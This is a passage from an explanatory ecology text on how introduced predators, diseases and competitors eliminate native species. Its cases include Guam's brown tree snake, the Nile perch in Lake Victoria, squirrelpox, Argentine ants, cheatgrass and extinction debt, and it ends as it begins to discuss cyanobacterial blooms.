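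The species that grew under *Gilbertiodendron* tended to have dense wood, and shade-tolerant species had about five times the odds of growing there, other things being equal. This is what one would expect if shade excludes many of the others. The best predictor of whether a species grew there was how common it was in the mixed forest nearby. Species that also grew in the *Gilbertiodendron* plots averaged 4.2 trees per hectare in the mixed forest, while those that did not averaged 1.1.

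That may mean that good competitors do well in both places. It may also mean that some of these species survive there only because seeds keep arriving from outside. In that case, they would dwindle if *Gilbertiodendron* replaced the surrounding forest too. A one-time survey of species cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Other sites have lost fewer species. At Ituri, two ten-hectare plots of *Gilbertiodendron* forest averaged 56 tree species per hectare (with individual hectares ranging from 18 to 101), compared with 68 in mixed forest. At Yangambi, Kearsley and colleagues estimated 46 species per hectare under *Gilbertiodendron* and 67 in mixed forest. Small animals were less varied as well as less numerous. In two surveys of litter samples, Torti and colleagues counted 139 and 204 apparent species of invertebrates under *Gilbertiodendron*, and 288 and 270 in mixed forest.

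None of these studies reports that *Gilbertiodendron* has driven a tree species extinct across a region. At Dja, Peh and colleagues found 125 identified species in the mixed plots that they did not find in the *Gilbertiodendron* plots, but all 125 were growing less than a kilometre away.

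## Introduced predators and diseases that eliminate native species

Unlike *Gilbertiodendron*, some introduced predators have eliminated native species across a whole island or lake, sometimes within a few decades. A competitor harms its rivals by using what they need, so a rival can survive wherever the competitor leaves some food, light or space. A predator or a lethal disease kills even individuals that have plenty to eat.

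Most predators leave some of their prey alive because they run short of food before they find the last ones. A predator with plenty of other food can keep hunting a species until none are left.

### How other food changes the outcome

A simple pair of equations for a predator and its prey is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

N is the number of prey and P is the number of predators. The prey population grows at rate r when it is small and there are no predators, and the habitat can support K prey. Each predator kills aN prey a year, each kill adds e new predators on average, and predators die at rate m.

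With the invented values r = 0.5 a year, K = 100, a = 0.02, e = 0.2 and m = 0.08, predators increase only while there are more than m/(ea) = 20 prey. With fewer prey, predators starve faster than they breed, and once fewer than r/a = 25 predators are left, the scarce prey increase again. The two populations settle at 20 each. In this model, a predator that eats only one species never eliminates it.

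If the predator also eats a second, abundant prey, that food can keep the predator population at 40 however few of the first prey remain. The first prey's growth rate when rare is then r − aP = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 a year. Its numbers fall a hundredfold in about 15 years and keep falling, because its decline doesn't reduce the number of predators. If the second prey supports only 20 predators, the rate is +0.1 and the first prey persists, so alternative food eliminates the first prey only when it supports enough predators. Ecologists call this effect of the abundant prey on the scarce one apparent competition, because one displaces the other without taking anything it needs.

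The model treats a as constant, but in practice a may fall as prey become scarce, because the survivors are hard to find or live where the predator does not go. The model also leaves out chance. A predator population with only one prey species can grow larger than the prey can support, and the last few prey may die by chance before the predators starve.

### Guam's birds and the brown tree snake

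Guam is an island of 541 square kilometres in the western Pacific, 1,740 kilometres from the nearest larger island. The brown tree snake, which climbs trees and hunts at night, is native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) suggests that the snake reached Guam in derelict vehicles and equipment that salvagers shipped from the New Guinea area after the Second World War. The salvagers worked by day, when the snakes would have been asleep inside.

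On Guam, the snake usually lays only three or four eggs at a time, and it took decades to spread across the island. In the 1960s, wildlife officials noticed that the southern third of Guam had no birds. By the end of the 1970s, birds were missing from the southern two thirds. By 1985, most bird species were gone or confined to small pockets at the northern tip.

Few people suspected that a snake was killing Guam's birds. Some blamed the pesticides used heavily against mosquitoes, but the leading theory was an introduced disease, like those that had devastated Hawaii's birds. Guam's wildlife agency hired Julie Savidge, a bird pathologist, to find the disease.

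Savidge (1986), in *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, reported no viruses in the birds she sampled, no parasites in their blood and no sign of an epidemic in 105 carcasses. She then placed healthy birds from the US mainland and nearby Saipan in the habitat where native birds remained. She exposed 106 to mosquitoes and other possible disease carriers, protected another 80, and gave about a third of all the birds a drug that suppresses the immune system. Mortality did not differ significantly between the exposed and protected groups. The test could have missed a disease that had already died out in the south, but a disease still moving north should have been present where she put the birds.

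The evidence pointed to the snake instead. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Savidge (1987) showed that the snake's range had expanded as the birds' range contracted. A disease could have spread in the same direction. But when she set out traps baited with live birds, snakes took many of them in areas where wild birds had declined and few or none where bird numbers were stable. She also trapped small mammals at sites where others had trapped them before the snake arrived. They had declined by 94% in field habitats but were still abundant in savanna, where snakes were rare.

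Many ornithologists doubted that a snake could become numerous enough to do this. Rodda and colleagues later estimated that it peaked at about 100 per hectare. Large snakes that live away from water or dens rarely exceed a few per hectare. Rodda and colleagues also added up the highest recorded density of each bird species, which gave a maximum of about 26 birds per hectare. At those densities, the snakes would have outnumbered the birds by four to one and outweighed them by at least as much. Snakes that depended on birds for food could not have stayed so numerous for long.

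They could because Guam is full of lizards, the snake's most common prey there according to the National Academies. Between 1993 and 1995, Rodda and colleagues fenced four patches of forest, each ten metres square, and counted the lizards as they cleared the vegetation. The two patches where snakes still hunted averaged 13,290 lizards per hectare, and the two where snakes had been absent for a year averaged 19,650. A comparable count in a Peruvian rainforest found 57 per hectare. The Guam patches were tiny and were counted after most of the birds had disappeared, but even the lower figure is more than 200 times the Peruvian one.

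Six of Guam's 12 native lizard species disappeared from the main island, and Rodda and colleagues think the snake probably caused several of those losses. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems*, argue that introduced prey kept the snake fed because these species had evolved alongside similar predators and could maintain their numbers. The birds had not evolved with such predators. One night a snake got into Savidge's aviary and ate three of six white-eyes, small songbirds that sleep side by side. The other three stayed on the branch, close to its head. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the idea that the species had no habit of fleeing when a neighbour disappeared.

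The snake even kills birds that it cannot eat. Haldre Rogers and her team fitted radio transmitters to roughly 400 fledglings of the Såli, a native starling. They found that snakes had failed to swallow almost half of the birds they killed, often because they had misjudged the size of their prey (Virginia Tech, 2024). These kills reduce the number of starlings without feeding the snakes, which can still hunt lizards.

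Wiles and colleagues (2003) give the fullest count of the damage in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*. They concluded that the snake had severely affected 22 bird species, including 17 of the 18 native ones. Twelve had probably stopped breeding on the main island, and eight others had declined by at least 90%, either across Guam or in the north. Species that could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon were the most likely to persist. Birds with large clutches also lasted longer, as one would expect if a higher population growth rate (r) offsets some of the killing. Large body size delayed a species' disappearance but did not prevent it.

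Forest birds fared worst. Rogers, Buhle and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*, report that ten of Guam's 12 native species had disappeared and that the other two were too rare to play their former role in the forest. Some of these losses were only local, and all five of Guam's former fruit-eating birds that they looked for still live on Saipan or Rota. But the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct.

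### What the loss of the birds did to the forest

About 70% of Guam's tree species have fleshy fruits that birds once ate and carried away. Rogers and colleagues studied two of these species, *Psychotria mariana* and *Premna serratifolia*, on Guam and on three nearby islands that still have birds. Seeds that had probably passed through a bird were two to four times as likely to germinate as seeds in whole fruits. The average *Psychotria* seed landed 0.73 metres from its parent on Guam and 5.37 metres away on the other islands. For *Premna*, the distances were 1.18 and 8.19 metres.

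About 95% of the seeds on Guam therefore fall under the parent's canopy, where Janzen and Connell would expect the tree's enemies to be concentrated. Rogers and colleagues planted seedlings both near and far from adults of the same species, and those planted far away survived better on all four islands. They combined these effects in a model and estimated that the loss of birds reduces the number of new seedlings by 61–72% for *Psychotria* and 87–92% for *Premna*.

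These are predictions for two small-seeded species. Young trees of both are indeed rare on Guam, but the island also has more introduced grazing animals than its neighbours, which could explain part of the shortage. In *Natural Experiment Demonstrates That Bird Loss Leads to Cessation of Dispersal*, Caves, Jennings and colleagues (2013) found that bird loss has also stopped native seeds from spreading from intact forest into degraded forest.

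The snake eliminated most of the native birds in Guam's forests but did not take over their roles, and no introduced bird has taken over the role of the native fruit-eaters. Guam is therefore a clear case of one species destroying many others, but not of one competitor taking their places.

### Lake Victoria's cichlids and the Nile perch

Lake Victoria covers 68,800 square kilometres of East Africa. Early in the twentieth century, it held more than 500 species of haplochromines, a group of mostly small cichlid fish, which had evolved there within about 15,000 years. The Nile perch is a large predatory fish from elsewhere in Africa. According to *Was Lates Late?* (Downing et al., 2013), someone secretly released it on the Ugandan side of the lake in 1954, after catches of native food fish had declined. Officials later released more, including 374 young perch at Entebbe in 1962 and 1963.

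For about twenty years, Nile perch seemed to have little effect. They then replaced most native species in Ugandan catches between 1982 and 1985, and in Tanzanian catches between 1983 and 1987.

Steady population growth alone may explain this delay. If the 374 perch from Entebbe had doubled in number every year, there would have been fewer than six per square kilometre after ten years and about 5,700 after twenty. Downing and colleagues fitted a similar growth curve and found that it could explain the timing across the whole lake.

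In *The invasion of an introduced predator, Nile perch*, Goudswaard and colleagues (2008) suggest instead that abundant haplochromine cichlids had kept the perch scarce. Adult haplochromines ate young perch and competed with them for food, so more young perch survived when trawlers depleted the haplochromines in the 1970s. If so, the lake had something close to a priority effect, in which established species hinder a newcomer, until fishing weakened it. The last haplochromines disappeared from the trawling grounds in 1987, after the perch boom and a year after the haplochromine fishery had closed, so fishing alone is unlikely to have eliminated them.

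Researchers commonly estimate that the lake lost about 200 species, or 40% of its endemic cichlids. This figure is rough because biologists extrapolated it to the whole lake from surveys of the Mwanza Gulf, a bay in Tanzania, and because the original estimate included threatened species as well as those that had disappeared.

Lake Victoria can lose cichlid species through interbreeding as well as predation. Many of the species can produce fertile hybrids, and they remain separate because females choose males by colour. Seehausen, van Alphen and Witte (1997), in *Cichlid Fish Diversity Threatened by Eutrophication That Curbs Sexual Selection*, found duller fish, fewer colour forms and fewer species where nutrient pollution had made the water murky. Females that cannot see colours well in murky water may mate with males of another species, and the two species can merge into one. A lake could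 lose many species in this way while its total number of fish stayed the same.

King and colleagues (2024), in *Anthropogenic Eutrophication Drives Major Food Web Changes in Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria*, date the start of the pollution in the gulf to around 1920, long before the perch boom. Species-level fish surveys did not begin there until the 1970s, too late to show what the lake was like before the pollution.

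In *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues (2024) looked for older evidence in two mud cores from the Mwanza Gulf, which covered about 200 years. They cut the cores into one-centimetre slices and identified 635 fish teeth. At the site nearer the shore, teeth from haplochromine cichlids became more common until about 1954 and then declined. Farther out, they had been declining since the early nineteenth century. Nile perch did not become abundant in the gulf until 1982 or 1983. Ngoepe and colleagues concluded that pollution started the decline of the smaller cichlids, that fishing may have started that of the larger ones, and that the perch may have sped up the collapse.

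The inshore core supports this order of events fairly well. The offshore core is harder to interpret, because the decline it records began about a century before the pollution or intensive fishing that is supposed to explain it. It also held far fewer teeth, perhaps a hundred spread over 28 slices. Ngoepe and colleagues could assign the teeth only to broad groups of fish, so the teeth cannot show when species disappeared. However, trawl surveys in the same gulf recorded a massive loss of species and fish biomass in the mid-1980s, as the perch multiplied.

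van Zwieten, Kolding and colleagues (2015), in *The Nile perch invasion in Lake Victoria*, asked whether the perch was a cause or a consequence of the cichlids' decline. It could well have been both. Pollution and fishing probably weakened many populations before the perch became common, and the perch then removed much of what was left. That is less tidy than the story of Guam, and the share of the 200 species that each cause accounts for is still unknown.

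After the haplochromines collapsed, the perch survived by eating its own young, a native shrimp and a small sardine-like fish called dagaa. The shrimp and dagaa had both become more abundant. Fishing boomed. According to *Effects of food quantity and quality on the life history of Daphnia* (2025), the perch, the introduced Nile tilapia and dagaa came to dominate the catch.

Some haplochromines survived along the shore, where perch were less common. Several groups have increased since the 1990s, when heavy fishing reduced the perch, but larger numbers do not restore lost species or genetic variety. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* (2024) reports genetic evidence of a severe population decline in cichlids that eat other fishes' eggs and young.

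### Squirrelpox and the red squirrel

A disease can make one competitor look much stronger than it is. Landowners began releasing North American grey squirrels in Britain in the nineteenth century, and greys have since replaced native red squirrels across most of England and Wales. This was long a standard example of competition. Greys are larger, live at higher densities and digest acorns better, and young reds do worse where greys are common.

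Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill. Tompkins, Sainsbury and colleagues (2002), in *Parapoxvirus causes a deleterious disease in red squirrels*, infected captive animals of both species. The reds developed severe disease and the greys stayed healthy. In *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease* (2003), Tompkins, White and Boots compared mathematical models with the replacement of reds in Norfolk. A model with competition alone predicted a slower replacement than had occurred, while one that also included the virus came much closer.

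If red squirrels were the only hosts, the virus would tend to die out as they became scarce, much as a predator with only one prey species starves when that prey runs out. Grey squirrels keep the virus circulating, as lizards kept the snakes fed on Guam. Naturalists could easily overlook its effect, because infected red squirrels die quickly and few are visibly ill at any one time.

Rushton and colleagues (2006), in *Disease threats posed by alien species*, estimated that red squirrels declined 17 to 25 times faster in regions where grey squirrels carried the squirrelpox virus than in regions where they did not. Those regions may have differed in other ways, so the virus may not explain the whole gap. Greys have also replaced reds in Italy, where researchers have found no squirrelpox, so competition alone can produce the same result. In much of Britain, though, the virus seems to have caused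 most of the decline.

### Conditions the cases share

In the equations above, a rare prey species declines whenever aP is greater than r. Poor defences increase a, a refuge reduces it for the survivors, and other food keeps P high. For a disease, P would stand for infected animals of the other host.

Red squirrels had little resistance to squirrelpox, and Guam's forest birds had no experience of a snake that climbs trees at night. The cichlids are a weaker example of native species lacking defences, because they had always lived with predatory catfish and fish-eating cichlids, though not with a predator as large and abundant as the perch. A lack of defences doesn't fully explain the losses on Guam either. Introduced birds declined there along with native ones, and even wary birds may not be safe where there are a hundred snakes per hectare.

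All three cases had some refuges, and most of the survivors are in them. Red squirrels survive on several British islands that have no grey squirrels. Every native lizard species that disappeared from Guam's main island survives on small islets that the snake had not reached by 1997. One of the two native forest bird species that remain on Guam is a swiftlet, which nests in caves. Most of Guam's forest birds had no comparable refuge, because the snake lived throughout the forest.

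The predator or virus did not depend on the species it was destroying, which is the most consistent feature of these cases. The threat therefore did not ease as the species became scarce, and recovery has mostly required people to intervene. On Guam, the native starling still breeds in an urban area of Andersen Air Force Base, where staff trap the snakes.

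## Introduced species that outcompete natives for food and space

The brown tree snake and the Nile perch harmed native species largely by eating them. Many introduced plants and ants instead displace natives by taking the light, water, food or nesting sites that natives need. The reason they can do this is not obvious, because native species have had thousands of years longer to adapt to local conditions.

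### Plants that leave their diseases behind

In its native range, a plant loses leaves, roots and seeds to fungi, viruses and insects that have evolved to live on it. When people carry a few of its seeds to another continent, most of these enemies stay behind. Ecologists call this enemy release. Even parasites that make the journey may die out, because a parasite that needs a dense host population to spread cannot persist when only a few hosts have arrived (Torchin and Mitchell, 2004).

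Some enemies gather where a plant is common and slow its growth there, so losing them should lower a₁₁ in the two-species equations. In the first worked case, a₁₁ was 1, a₂₁ was 0.8 and both species persisted. If species 1 loses these enemies and a₁₁ falls to 0.7, its abundance when alone rises to 1.43, and the growth rate of species 2 when rare drops from +0.2r₂ to about −0.14r₂. Species 1 then excludes species 2 because it is more abundant, although each individual harms species 2 no more than before.

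Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, compared the diseases of 473 European plant species at home and in the United States, where all of them now grow wild. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungi and 24% fewer kinds of virus infected each species in the United States. Torchin and Mitchell say that the same plants escaped more than 90% of their native pathogens. This figure is presumably higher because it leaves out the pathogens the plants picked up after arriving. Mitchell and Power also found that plants that escaped more of their pathogens were more widely reported as harmful.

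The number of pathogen species is only a rough guide to how much damage they do. *Impotent pathogens and invasive success* describes a more direct test on black cherry, a North American tree that has invaded Europe. The test used *Pythium*, a group of soil organisms that rot roots. *Pythium* from American soil caused at least 151% more root rot and at least 64% more deaths in black cherry seedlings than *Pythium* from European soil.

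To outcompete its new neighbours, an introduced plant has to suffer less from enemies than they do, and suffering less than its relatives at home may not be enough. Colautti and colleagues (2004) reviewed studies of both comparisons. Introduced species generally had fewer enemies than they did at home, but studies within a single community tended to find that they suffered about as much as the natives beside them. Enemy release is therefore common, but how often it decides which species wins is much less clear.

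An introduced plant's escape from its pathogens wears off over time. *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges* (Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2010) reports that, among 124 European plants in North America, those introduced 400 years ago had six times as many pathogens as those introduced 40 years ago. Older arrivals have also spread more widely and so met more diseases, which may explain part of the gap. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, describes a study that found a similar pattern in Europe, where plant parasites increasingly use many non-native plants after a few centuries. These parasites tend to be able to live on many hosts. The build-up may not help native plants much, because pathogens that accumulate on an introduced plant may spread to them too, as *Seasonal Dynamics of Foliar Fungi Associated with the Invasive Plant Ageratina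 adenophora* notes.

### Argentine ants that stop fighting each other

The Argentine ant comes from the Paraná River basin in South America. Trade probably carried it abroad in the 1800s, and according to *Potential Distribution of Linepithema humile*, it now lives on six continents and in 36 countries.

Ants from neighbouring nests often fight in Argentina, but in California workers from nests many kilometres apart usually treat each other as nestmates, forming what biologists call a supercolony. The largest supercolony in Europe stretches more than 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of Portugal, Spain and France, according to *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*.

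Holway, Suarez and Case tested in 1998 whether this peace helps the ants. They paired colonies in the laboratory, some from nests that fought each other and some from nests that did not. In the peaceful pairs, fewer workers died and more foraged. These pairs collected more food, raised more young and ended with more workers. Less fighting lowers a₁₁, just as fewer diseases do, because nests of the same species no longer hold each other's numbers down.

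Larger numbers then help against other species. In northern California, Holway watched Argentine ants and native ants compete at baits. Native species tended either to find food quickly or to defend it well, whereas Argentine ants did both. They seem to have defended food well mostly because they were numerous, since individual workers were not especially good fighters.

Tsutsui and colleagues proposed in 2000 that the lack of fighting between Argentine ant colonies in California was an accidental result of the species' introduction. Ants recognise nestmates by chemical cues that are partly inherited, so genetically similar ants may smell alike and fail to recognise each other as strangers. Californian populations had much less genetic variety than populations in Argentina, as expected if a few founders started them, and less genetic variety was associated with less fighting.

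Later work complicates this account. *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants* concludes that another ant that forms supercolonies, *Lasius neglectus*, probably had little variety in its chemical cues before people moved it. Peace between nests also cannot explain why some Argentine ant supercolonies do better than others. *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) compared four supercolonies in Japan and linked the success of the most widespread one to its broad diet.

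Schulze-Sylvester, Corronca and Paris (2018), in *Growing Industries, Growing Invasions?*, found the Argentine ant in irrigated vineyards near the Andean town of Cafayate, but the dry shrubland around them had kept it from spreading further. Native ants that tolerate drought have a refuge in dry areas like this.

In New Zealand, many Argentine ant invasions ended without anyone intervening. Cooling and colleagues surveyed 150 sites where the ants had been recorded and reported in 2012 that 40% of the populations had disappeared. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, which discusses their results, gives a survival time of 10 to 18 years. Many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two. Where the Argentine ants had disappeared, the other ants had at least partly recovered.

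*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* suggests that the ants ate too much of their prey. Elsewhere, Argentine ants eat the most animal food at the edge of their advance and less the longer they have occupied a site. Disease is another possible cause, since genetically similar ants may be vulnerable to the same infections. Neither explanation has much direct evidence from New Zealand, and neither explains why Argentine ants have lasted more than a century in California.

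### Cheatgrass and fire

Cheatgrass is an annual grass from Eurasia that now covers large areas of the dry western United States. Sagebrush once grew on much of this land, in clumps separated by bare soil and native grasses. Fires tended to go out at the gaps between these shrubs.

Cheatgrass grows in the gaps between sagebrush shrubs. It sprouts in autumn or early spring, uses water in the upper soil before many native plants start growing, and sets seed. By early summer it is dead and dry, and fire can spread through it from one shrub to the next. The most common sagebrush species cannot resprout after a fire, and their seeds do not travel far or survive long in the soil. Enough cheatgrass seeds usually survive for the grass to return within a year or two, and it can then carry another fire before young sagebrush has matured.

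A 2013 study by Balch and colleagues compared burning in cheatgrass and other vegetation across 650,000 square kilometres of the Great Basin. Cheatgrass dominated at least 6% of the region. Between 2000 and 2009, 13% of that land burned, compared with 0.5–6% of the land under other types of vegetation. At that rate, a patch of cheatgrass burns about once every 78 years. Cheatgrass tends to grow in places that are already dry and disturbed, which could account for part of the difference. But fires that crossed several types of vegetation were also more likely to have started in cheatgrass, which is harder to explain if the grass has no effect on fire.

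Cheatgrass modifies its environment, as *Gilbertiodendron* does with its shade and deep litter, but cheatgrass does so within years. The change also shows hysteresis. Heavy grazing helped cheatgrass spread by weakening the native grasses, but removing the cattle does not bring the sagebrush back once the land burns too often.

Other introduced grasses change habitats for animals. According to *Habitat restoration opportunities, climatic niche contraction, and conservation biogeography*, they have covered once-bare ground in California's San Joaquin Desert with a dense mat of dead stems. The native lizard *Gambelia sila* can no longer run, hunt or bask there.

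An introduced plant can cover the ground without being the stronger competitor. Introduced annual plants have replaced native perennial grasses across 9.2 million hectares of California. Yet when ecologists added seeds of native perennials to a grassland in the south of the state, the natives persisted and markedly suppressed the annuals. The natives also needed less water from deep soil, less nitrate and less light, so by Tilman's rule they should win. A shortage of native seed may explain much of the annuals' dominance in such places.

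### The number and frequency of introductions

Even a species that would grow well when rare can die out by chance while it has only a few members. Ecologists use the term "propagule pressure" for how many individuals arrive and how often.

Suppose each arriving individual has an independent 2% chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants. The chance that at least one of n individuals succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. Spreading releases over several years can improve the odds. If half of all years are so bad that every newcomer dies, a single release of a hundred individuals has a 43% chance of success, while five releases of twenty in different years have a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. But smaller releases can do worse if a species needs a minimum number of individuals to find mates or hold a patch of ground.

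Settlers introduced birds to New Zealand, and Veltman, Nee and Crawley found in 1996 that the effort people put into introducing a species strongly predicted whether it established. But the settlers did not divide their effort at random, and may have persisted with birds that already looked promising.

Gough Island in the South Atlantic is one of the most isolated places on Earth. *Eco-Defense against Invasions* reports 233 recorded landings there since the 1600s and 71 established species of introduced insects, or about one species for every three or four landings. Nobody knows how many other species came ashore and died.

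Repeated introductions do not change whether a species grows when rare. If it declines when rare, its numbers fall again as soon as people stop adding to them. The exception is a priority effect, in which a large enough introduction can push the newcomer past the share at which it begins to outcompete the natives.

Ricciardi (2007) estimates that species now invade new regions at rates several orders of magnitude higher than in prehistory. Most evidence about invasions therefore comes from a period when people were introducing species unusually quickly.

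### How many introduced species succeed

According to a common rule of thumb, the "tens rule", about a tenth of introduced species establish themselves in the wild and about a tenth of those become harmful. Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter, who popularised it in the 1990s, used "a tenth" to mean between 5% and 20%.

In some large counts, about 9% of introduced species become established, and about 9% of established species become harmful. People have brought about 22,000 plant species to New Zealand, and 2,069 of them now grow wild. More than 200 ant species have established themselves abroad, according to *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, and an international database lists 19 of them as invasive. The 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, counted 37,000 established alien species, more than 3,500 of them harmful.

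But rates vary widely around the overall figure. In the IPBES assessment, about 6% of established alien plants were harmful, compared with 22% of established alien invertebrates. Jeschke and Strayer (2005) studied fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread widely. That is about one introduced species in four, compared with one in a hundred under the tens rule. Spreading widely is a different test from doing harm, however.

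Missing records can bias these rates in either direction. Most failed introductions leave no trace, as *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* points out, so the recorded success rate is probably too high. But some species that seem harmless today will spread later. Rouget (2016) discusses this backlog as an "invasion debt".

All of these rates measure how often introduced species become harmful or widespread. Taking over a whole community is a much stricter standard, so the share of introductions that meet it must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

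Figures for extinctions are harder to compare. The IPBES assessment found that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* gives the 16% as the share to which they contributed, which understates their role. An earlier count in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* was lower, with invasive species listed as one cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions (33%) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (25%). All these counts include predators, grazing animals and diseases as well as competitors.

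### Whether competitors cause few extinctions or only slow ones

Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, pointed out that introduced predators and diseases have caused many well-documented extinctions, but surprisingly few native species have disappeared because of competition from introduced ones. Competition may seldom cause extinction, or it may just take longer to do so. Davis concluded that competition is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction globally, or even within most communities.

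The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines added evidence from islands in 2008. New Zealand has more than 2,000 introduced plant species growing wild, slightly more than it has native ones, but only three documented extinctions of native plants. Like other islands they examined, it has gained far more plant species than it has lost. They also found that predators caused four fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to invasive species.

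Sax gave the journalist Zimmer (2008) this reason for the difference: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor has the advantage only where conditions suit it. In California, many native plants that the introduced grasses displaced elsewhere still grow on serpentine, a poor soil high in toxic metals. *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded* describes these outcrops as refuges.

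The opposing view is that species in such refuges may already be on the way out. Ecologists say that a landscape carries an "extinction debt" when it still contains species that will disappear if conditions stay as they are. A simple model, older than this dispute, shows how that can happen:

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

Here p is the fraction of suitable patches that a plant occupies, c is the rate at which occupied patches send out seeds that colonise empty ones, and e is the rate at which the plant dies out in occupied patches. The plant persists only if c is greater than e, and p then settles at 1 − e/c.

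Suppose c is 0.02 a year and e is 0.01, so that the plant occupies half the patches. An introduced grass then moves in. It shrinks the patches, which raises e to 0.015, and it fills the ground between them, which lowers c to 0.012. The plant is now certain to disappear in this model. But a century later it still occupies 24% of the patches, and it needs about 950 years to fall to 1%. A botanist who visited after a hundred years would find it in plenty of places. (These numbers are invented, and in a real landscape with few patches, chance would probably remove the last populations sooner.)

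Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, applied a more detailed model of this kind to measurements from a Californian landscape of serpentine patches and European grasses. The grasses had greatly reduced the natives' chances of survival by shrinking their refuges and making it harder for seeds to travel between them. Where the model predicted extinction, it could take hundreds of years, which is longer than many plant invasions have been under way.

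Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, agree with Davis that nobody has shown that introduced plants alone drove a native plant extinct. But they think extinction is the wrong thing to look for. They divide the path to extinction into six thresholds, which run from a shrinking population, through the loss of living plants and then buried seeds at individual sites, to the loss of the whole species. They find abundant evidence that native species have crossed the early thresholds.

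In New Zealand, botanists returned to a site after 26 years of invasion by the vine *Clematis vitalba* and could not find 24% of its native plant species, including at least four threatened ones. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but none of the tall trees. Tall trees may resist the vine, or they may live so long that 26 years is too short to tell.

Downey and Richardson also examined the international Red List of threatened species and found 196 plants for which a specific introduced plant is listed as a threat. Of these, 78 were declining, 31 were stable, 6 were increasing and 81 had no listed trend. This supports their concern, but many of these plants also face other threats, and any list of species at risk will include many that are declining.

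A short record cannot rule out a slow process, as the debt argument holds, but Davis and Sax's claims about what has already happened are better supported. Downey and Richardson themselves point out that an introduced plant can eliminate a native species only if it reaches the native's entire range and harms it throughout, which is improbable for a widespread species. A forecast that runs for centuries also depends on the invader staying dominant for that long. Introduced plants accumulate diseases over about the same period, and the Argentine ant declined substantially in New Zealand in less than two decades. In a 31-year record from Californian serpentine, the introduced grass *Bromus hordeaceus* moved into the natives' refuges several times and then retreated.

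Some observations could distinguish between the two views. If there is a large extinction debt, older invasions should have eliminated more native species than recent ones of similar extent, and short-lived natives should disappear first. The number of native species in a place today should also reflect how far the invader had spread decades ago. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* applied this kind of test to habitat loss in 147 fragments of European grassland. The number of specialist long-lived plant species fitted the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests a debt. Specialist butterflies, which are much shorter-lived, showed no sign of one.

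The most direct test would be to clear the invader from around some refuges but not others, and see whether native plants recolonise empty patches faster than they die out from occupied ones. Counting the species at a site cannot show this, because new arrivals can hide losses and buried seeds can outlive the last visible plant by decades. Researchers would need to track seed production, deaths, seeds arriving and seeds leaving. Introduced plants have harmed natives through each of these four processes somewhere, but in 2016 Downey and Richardson knew of no study that had measured all four for a single native species.

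## Cyanobacterial blooms in nutrient-rich lakes

Lake algae can divide every few days, so one kind can go from scarce to dominant within a summer, whereas an introduced grass may take decades to displace its neighbours. Ecologists call this rapid growth a bloom. In nutrient-rich lakes, the algae that bloom are often cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that photosynthesise as plants do. Their ancient relatives first put lasting oxygen into the atmosphere. The species that blooms has often lived in the lake for years in small numbers.

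In 2007, *Microcystis*, one of the most common bloom-forming genera, piled up in China's Lake Taihu and overwhelmed the city of Wuxi's drinking-water plants. Song, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Cyanobacterial Blooms*, report that the crisis affected more than 4 million people. A toxic bloom in Lake Erie forced Toledo, Ohio, to shut off water to more than 500,000 people.

### How a bloom forms

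A bloom needs nutrients, which often come from sewage or farmland. Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Competition for nutrients and light* that at high nutrient levels, algae may compete mainly for light rather than for nutrients. Their different nutrient needs then do less to help them coexist, and one species is more likely to displace the others, as in Gause's test tubes.

In warm, calm weather, the sun heats the surface water, which floats on the cold water below, and a light wind cannot mix the two. Many algae then slowly sink out of the light, but *Microcystis* can float because its cells contain up to several thousand gas vesicles, which are tiny hollow protein cylinders. Some cyanobacteria also sink when they build up heavy carbohydrates in bright light, and rise again as they use them up.

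A dense bloom changes the water in ways that help it continue. It shades whatever lives below, and its photosynthesis uses up dissolved carbon dioxide and makes the water more alkaline. Cyanobacteria can still get carbon by pumping in bicarbonate. According to Song and colleagues, more alkaline water also led cells to make more gas-vesicle protein and float better. *Microcystis* also stores surplus phosphorus, and in one experiment it kept growing after ten days of shortage.

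Small grazing animals such as the water flea *Daphnia* can clear a lake of edible algae, but large colonies and long filaments are hard to eat. Many *Microcystis* strains also make liver toxins called microcystins, which some experiments suggest deter grazers. But *Influence of cyanobacteria, mixotrophic flagellates, and virioplankton size fraction on transcription* cites genetic and physiological evidence against the idea that microcystins evolved for this purpose, though they could still protect the cells today.

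### The rule for competition in well-mixed water

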